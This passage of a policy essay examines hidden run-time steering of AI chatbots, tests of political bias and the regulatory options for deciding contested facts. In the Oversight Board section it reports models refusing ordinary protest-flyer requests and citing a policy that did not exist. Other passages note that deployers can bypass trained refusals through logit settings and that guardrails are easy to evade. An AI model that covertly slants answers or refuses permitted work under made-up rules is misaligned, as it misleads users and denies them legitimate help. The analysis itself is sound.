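Access also creates security risks. Each person or computer that can reach the weights is another opportunity for theft. The same settings may also contain the rules that block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and publishing them would show attackers what to avoid. These risks are a good reason to show the full settings only to a few vetted auditors, and to publish only hashes of the settings and the auditors' conclusions.

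The privacy objection applies mainly to logs, which may contain medical questions, legal problems and other personal matters. Hardware protection reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *TDXRay* shows that the operator of a protected server can work out users' prompts by watching how the program accesses memory. Replaying real conversations would also expose them to auditors, so doing this requires the users' consent or very careful handling.

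For most questions about belief selection, an auditor could avoid much of this conflict by writing its own test questions about disputed facts. It could have them run on the company's premises, with each prompt, steering rule and sampler setting switched on and off in turn. The weights would not leave the company, and the tests would not use any user's conversations. The company would still have to prove that the test system matched the live one, which it could do through attestation.

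Steering that varies from person to person would be harder to test this way, because the auditor's invented users might not trigger it. The auditor could read the code to find which personal details the rule uses, then create test accounts with those details. But if another model predicts who is receptive, the relevant details may not be obvious from the code. The auditor might then need volunteers with real accounts, as in the Princeton study, and a record of the settings the system applied to each answer.

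## Who should decide which version of a contested fact a model asserts

Attestation can prove that a rule favouring Popov ran exactly as its operator declared, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule should exist. Some people would leave that decision to the provider, and others to the deployer, the government, the user or an independent reviewer. Still others think nobody should choose and the model should describe the dispute instead. These proposals suit different kinds of question, so they conflict less than they seem to.

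### Settled, changing and disputed questions

When a fact is settled, a model should simply assert it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently spread. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though the AI summaries above some search results called for more caution. Giving each false story equal time with the truth would have made the chatbots less useful, and hardly anyone argues for doing so.

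When a fact changes over time, the operator's job is to keep the sources up to date and have the model say how recent its information is. This takes competence more than authority, and few people would object to steering a model to name the current holder of an office.

The hard cases are disputed facts, such as the credit for radio, and disputed values, such as whether sanctions are justified.

Deciding which group a question belongs to gives an operator considerable power, since the operator can end a dispute by calling it settled. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* shows how easily the groups are confused. It argues that some right-leaning positions conflict with "scientific consensus or universal human rights", so a model that voiced them for balance would be treating facts or basic rights as relative. A scientific consensus is a good reason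 to treat a factual question as settled, but an appeal to human rights is a moral argument, and people who accept the same rights still disagree about how they apply.

### Describing the dispute

For disputed questions, the most popular default is to have the model say who holds each view and why. Most models already do this for the invention of radio, but they do it much less consistently in politics. The Washington Post's test of six models sorted their answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder, the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments were:

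- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 80 per cent
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70 per cent
- Gab's Arya: 50 per cent
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8: 43 per cent
- xAI's Grok 4.3: 40 per cent
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7 per cent

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 per cent of its answers, and Claude did so in 57 per cent. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once.

The Post limited answers to 30 words and used the programming interfaces without personalisation, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. A model that would give both sides in a longer answer might drop one to fit the limit, so the test probably overstates how one-sided ordinary answers are. But Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit can't fully explain the other models' results.

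The usual objection is false balance. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Some readers will admire the answer for being complete, while others will think it makes conquest seem respectable. Defenders of the default reply that a model can describe a dispute without giving each side equal space or treating their evidence as equally good. That is true, but somebody still has to decide how much space each side deserves, so the default only narrows the choice.

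This default also helps auditors, who can watch for the usual mention of a dispute disappearing.

### Providers and their published rules

Providers already decide most of these questions, and some publish their rules. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, barred the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving viewpoints out. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive ones, but to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

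The argument for letting providers decide is that they know their systems best and can correct problems that begin in training. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which scholars at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. Fortune (2026) adds that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

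The researchers found that state-controlled media had entered the training data, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. A provider that does not adjust such a model therefore lets whoever publishes the most text influence the answer. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher not involved in the study, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources.

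Critics object that nobody elected these companies. Lasser writes that control of the models gives them a power that no unelected body should have. Outsiders can dispute the companies' rules once they are published, but they still have no vote on them, and the published rules may not describe what the model does.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Working from an Australian internet address, it asked them for material such as protest flyers and critical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about places that restrict political criticism and 14 per cent of requests about places that permit it. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the first group as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey,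 and the second as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, when refusing a request. As far as the Board could tell, no such policy existed, and the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning one.

The Board used only a few prompts and could not determine the cause. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger to protesters rather than any merit in the government. Overcautious safety behavior could produce much of the pattern without any government asking for it, although the danger is much smaller for someone protesting in Brisbane. Refusals are also easier to notice than belief selection.

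The Oversight Board wants companies to publish the government requests they receive that affect model output, and to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has influenced an answer. Publishing the requests would help expose governments that order slanted answers. Companies can tell users about an influence only if they know about it themselves. If a model avoids some answers because of its training text, there is no request to disclose, so the Board also asks companies to look for this behavior and correct it.

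### Deployers within limits

A deployer often has good reasons to want a model to present one side of a question. A debating club needs one-sided arguments, and a church may want an assistant that answers from its own doctrine. Anthropic's constitution makes balance on contested topics a default that businesses building on Claude can adjust, but it forbids them to turn the model against its users' basic interests.

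The main worry is that users may not know whose view they are getting. A clear label would address much of this worry, but it describes the slant the deployer intended, which may not match the model's actual slant. For example, a user who relied on Gab's conservative label for Arya would have corrected for the wrong slant.

A more basic problem is that a deployer can bypass limits that depend on the model's training. A model can learn to refuse an instruction to deceive users that it reads as text, but a deployer who adds 0.5 to the logit of "Popov" gives it no instruction to refuse. The provider can prevent this on its own servers by not offering such a setting, or forbid it in a contract. With open weights, nothing technical stops the deployer, and the provider can enforce a licence only if it finds out about the change.

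Brookings, an American research institute, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most guardrails against politicisation were easy to get around. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the exceptions.

### Users and voters

If people disagree about values, one answer is to let each user choose. Users could select a conservative, socialist or religious perspective in a setting, and the model would follow it openly. This respects the user's judgement and makes the slant visible to the person it affects.

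Opponents of letting users choose fear that people would pick whatever confirmed their views and no longer share a common set of facts. This fear is most reasonable for settled facts, where a user's preference is no reason to change the answer. It is less reasonable for values, since people already choose newspapers and churches that match their own.

User choice is less helpful for disputed facts. Someone who asks who invented radio usually doesn't know the answer is disputed, so the model has to describe the dispute before the user can pick a side. Software can also infer a choice that the user never made. The Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's memory, without being asked, moved answers slightly toward a user's own party.

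Lasser suggests letting citizens vote on parts of the system prompt that guides their government's own AI agents. The prompt could include the country's constitution. Lasser also warns that if every agent leans the same way, decisions become less diverse and one mistake can spread everywhere. Companies could also train leanings into the model, which voters would find much harder to inspect than the prompt.

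### Governments that require neutrality

The US government requires neutrality in the models it buys. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the answers.

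The second principle allows ideological judgements that the user prompts or can readily see, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A hidden rule favouring one party's account of an event would therefore break it, but an open setting might not. A hidden rule favouring a sponsor's product isn't obviously ideological, though it could break the first principle.

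OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, put the order into practice. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and set up a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The Department of Energy issued its own instructions to contracting officers on 8 May. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and that the guidance expires on 11 December 2027.

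The required paperwork would reveal little about steering. Vendors must supply a use policy, user guides, a channel for feedback and documents summarising the model's training, risks and test scores. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies can also choose to ask about "enterprise-level controls and third-party modifications", which would cover a steering rule. Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding the model's weights. Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that the new rules largely don't apply to existing contracts.

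An agency that wanted to test neutrality would need an agreed measure, and published tests have given conflicting results. In the Post's test, Grok leaned left more often than right. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, but they also used different questions and scoring, so a vendor could pass one and fail the other with the same model.

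The order has also attracted suspicion because it names only one side's ideology, giving "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes) as its example of an ideological dogma. A later administration could keep the word "neutral" and change the example.

A government can require models to favour its political position rather than be neutral, as China does. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a technical standard from 2024, providers are to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the second group, which includes questions about China's political system and history. Because refusing is not enough to comply, the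 model has to give acceptable answers, and belief selection is one way to produce them.

Supporters of the American approach can fairly reply that choosing what a government buys is very different from controlling what everybody reads. The difference is smaller when a government applies its standard of accuracy to products sold to the public, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has proposed.

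### Independent reviewers

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for having specialised institutions decide. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. Independent bodies would test systems before release and judge complaints afterwards.

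This standard works well for settled facts but is harder to apply to "Popov invented radio", which is defensible under some definitions. A reviewer could still object to the missing qualification, because a model that stores both this claim and a competing one, but states one as certain, expresses more confidence than its probabilities justify.

Evans and colleagues recognise that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. A reviewer might reduce that risk by judging the company's procedures instead of deciding contested facts, such as who invented radio. It could check whether the company follows its published rules, has an undisclosed steering policy, and holds rival claims to the same standard of evidence.

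The Oversight Board is the closest existing example of a body that could make this decision. It can make binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, but when it tested language models, it could only make recommendations to the companies behind them, and it saw only the models' answers.

### A small hidden tilt under EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice violates the article only if it meets every element of the ban. The table shows how these elements apply to two hidden logit rules, each of which raises the share of answers asserting one claim from 50 to 62 per cent.

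| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Rule favouring "Popov" | Rule favouring one party's account of a scandal before an election |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Met | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable: users read the words consciously, but the operator hides the reason for them | Arguable, and stronger if internal records show the aim |
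| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful: most readers decide nothing on the basis of the answer | Arguable |
| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Unlikely | Plausible for some voters, but hard to prove for any one of them |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not | Unclear: a changed vote is not obviously a harm to the voter |

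The Popov rule almost certainly falls outside the ban, and even the election rule would be a difficult case. Under a rule of this kind, about 12 per cent of users read the opposite of the claim they would otherwise have read, and the rest see no change. Camargo's description of such a tilt as a tiny effect on each person that adds up across a population therefore doesn't quite fit. The effect on the 12 per cent could be substantial, but neither those users nor a regulator can tell who was affected.

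The Act gives a regulator some help because it covers harm to a "group of persons" as well as to an individual, and because the regulator can show an aim to distort behaviour instead of proving that effect. A settings file or an internal message might therefore be more useful evidence than any measurement of the model's answers. The Act's preamble says that ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not manipulation in itself.

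The Act's transparency duties don't fill the gap. Article 50, which the 2024 text scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content as artificial. A chatbot could meet both duties and still favour Popov, because neither concerns which claims it asserts.

The Act also does not give outside researchers a general right to inspect a system. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access to the model, including its source code. But that power concerns the model and its provider, so it might not cover a rule that a separate deployer added. The Digital Services Act does require the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits and share data with approved researchers. An assistant has these duties only if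 the Commission designates it as one of those services.

That law makes platforms explain the main factors that determine what they recommend. Camargo sees it mainly as a model for future rules. A similar rule for assistants could require companies to disclose any run-time policy that systematically favours certain arguments or products. Camargo doesn't argue that present law requires this.

### Consumer protection and advertising

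American consumer law comes closer to covering a hidden slant, at least as the FTC proposed to interpret it on 1 July 2026. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers answers away from what they reasonably expect. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that companies advertise their models as accurate and objective, so consumers expect the models to aim for accuracy, and a company that secretly aims for something else misleads them.

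The proposal focuses more on the intention behind an answer than on its truth. According to Spencer Fane (2026), honest errors caused by technical limits are not violations in themselves, and companies may still block illegal content. A hidden rule that favours Popov could count as deceptive even though each answer is defensible. The FTC would also have to show that the deception was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. This would be easier to show if people had chosen the assistant for its objectivity.

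A company could avoid liability by disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of those consumers expect. The FTC would require this disclosure to be clear, not buried in the terms of service. Disclosure may protect consumers less than it seems to, because people in the autocomplete experiments shifted their opinions even when they knew about the bias.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that developers make subjective choices at every stage of building a model, so there is no "unaltered" model for a company to return to. It also argues that the First Amendment protects those choices and that the proposal would restrict speech according to viewpoint. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the FTC could become an "arbiter of truth". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency misunderstands how companies build models and what "accurate"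 means.

The point about baselines holds for training, because there is no neutral way to choose training text, but it is weaker for run-time steering. An auditor with access can compare how a model behaves with a logit rule switched on and off. That comparison would show what the company had added, which is enough for a law against secret additions, even though it wouldn't show that the model was fair without the rule.

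The FTC's own examples are broader. One, quoted in Arnold & Porter (2026), is a hypothetical company that secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Another, according to Inside Privacy, is Colorado's AI law, which could make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes and so, in the FTC's view, push them to alter answers. The agency suggests that federal law should prevail where state law conflicts with the FTC Act. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise about ideologically motivated companies speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's measured results. The consultation closed on 31 July 2026, and there is no sign yet of a final version.

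The legal case against paid slanting is stronger than the case against political slanting. Camargo cites the FTC's guidance on endorsements, which calls for disclosure when a commercial relationship might affect how people interpret a recommendation. European rules on unfair commercial practices ban hidden payment for a higher place in search results. In these cases the payment makes the concealment objectionable, however small the slant and however good the product. Political slanting has no equally simple test, since an operator may slant answers out of conviction, without being paid.

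### Whether publishing system prompts would help

Publishing system prompts is the most common proposal for openness, and xAI adopted it after the South Africa incident. The executive order also treats a vendor's system prompt as one way to disclose ideological judgements. Publication is useful because it let the New York Times test how each change to Grok's prompt affected the answers, and because employees know outsiders may read what they write.

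Publishing the system prompt would not reveal steering, fine-tuning or a second prompt that the company had left out. The Decoder observed that Grok's answers on trans rights in the Post's test matched Elon Musk's public position, unlike many of its other answers, and inferred that someone had probably intervened on that topic. The match is weak evidence, since training or a web search could also have produced it. But nobody could confirm or rule out an intervention by reading the prompt alone, and an innocent-looking prompt might reassure people about a system slanted by other means.

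A fuller disclosure would cover everything that affects answers on contested subjects at run time: prompts, rules about sources, activation directions, logit rules and any variation between users. Companies could give the sensitive details to an auditor and publish a short statement, for example that no run-time rule favours a party, government or advertiser. Dishonest companies could sign it too, but they would be easier to prosecute for a false statement than for silence, and employees who knew about a hidden rule could contradict a specific public claim.
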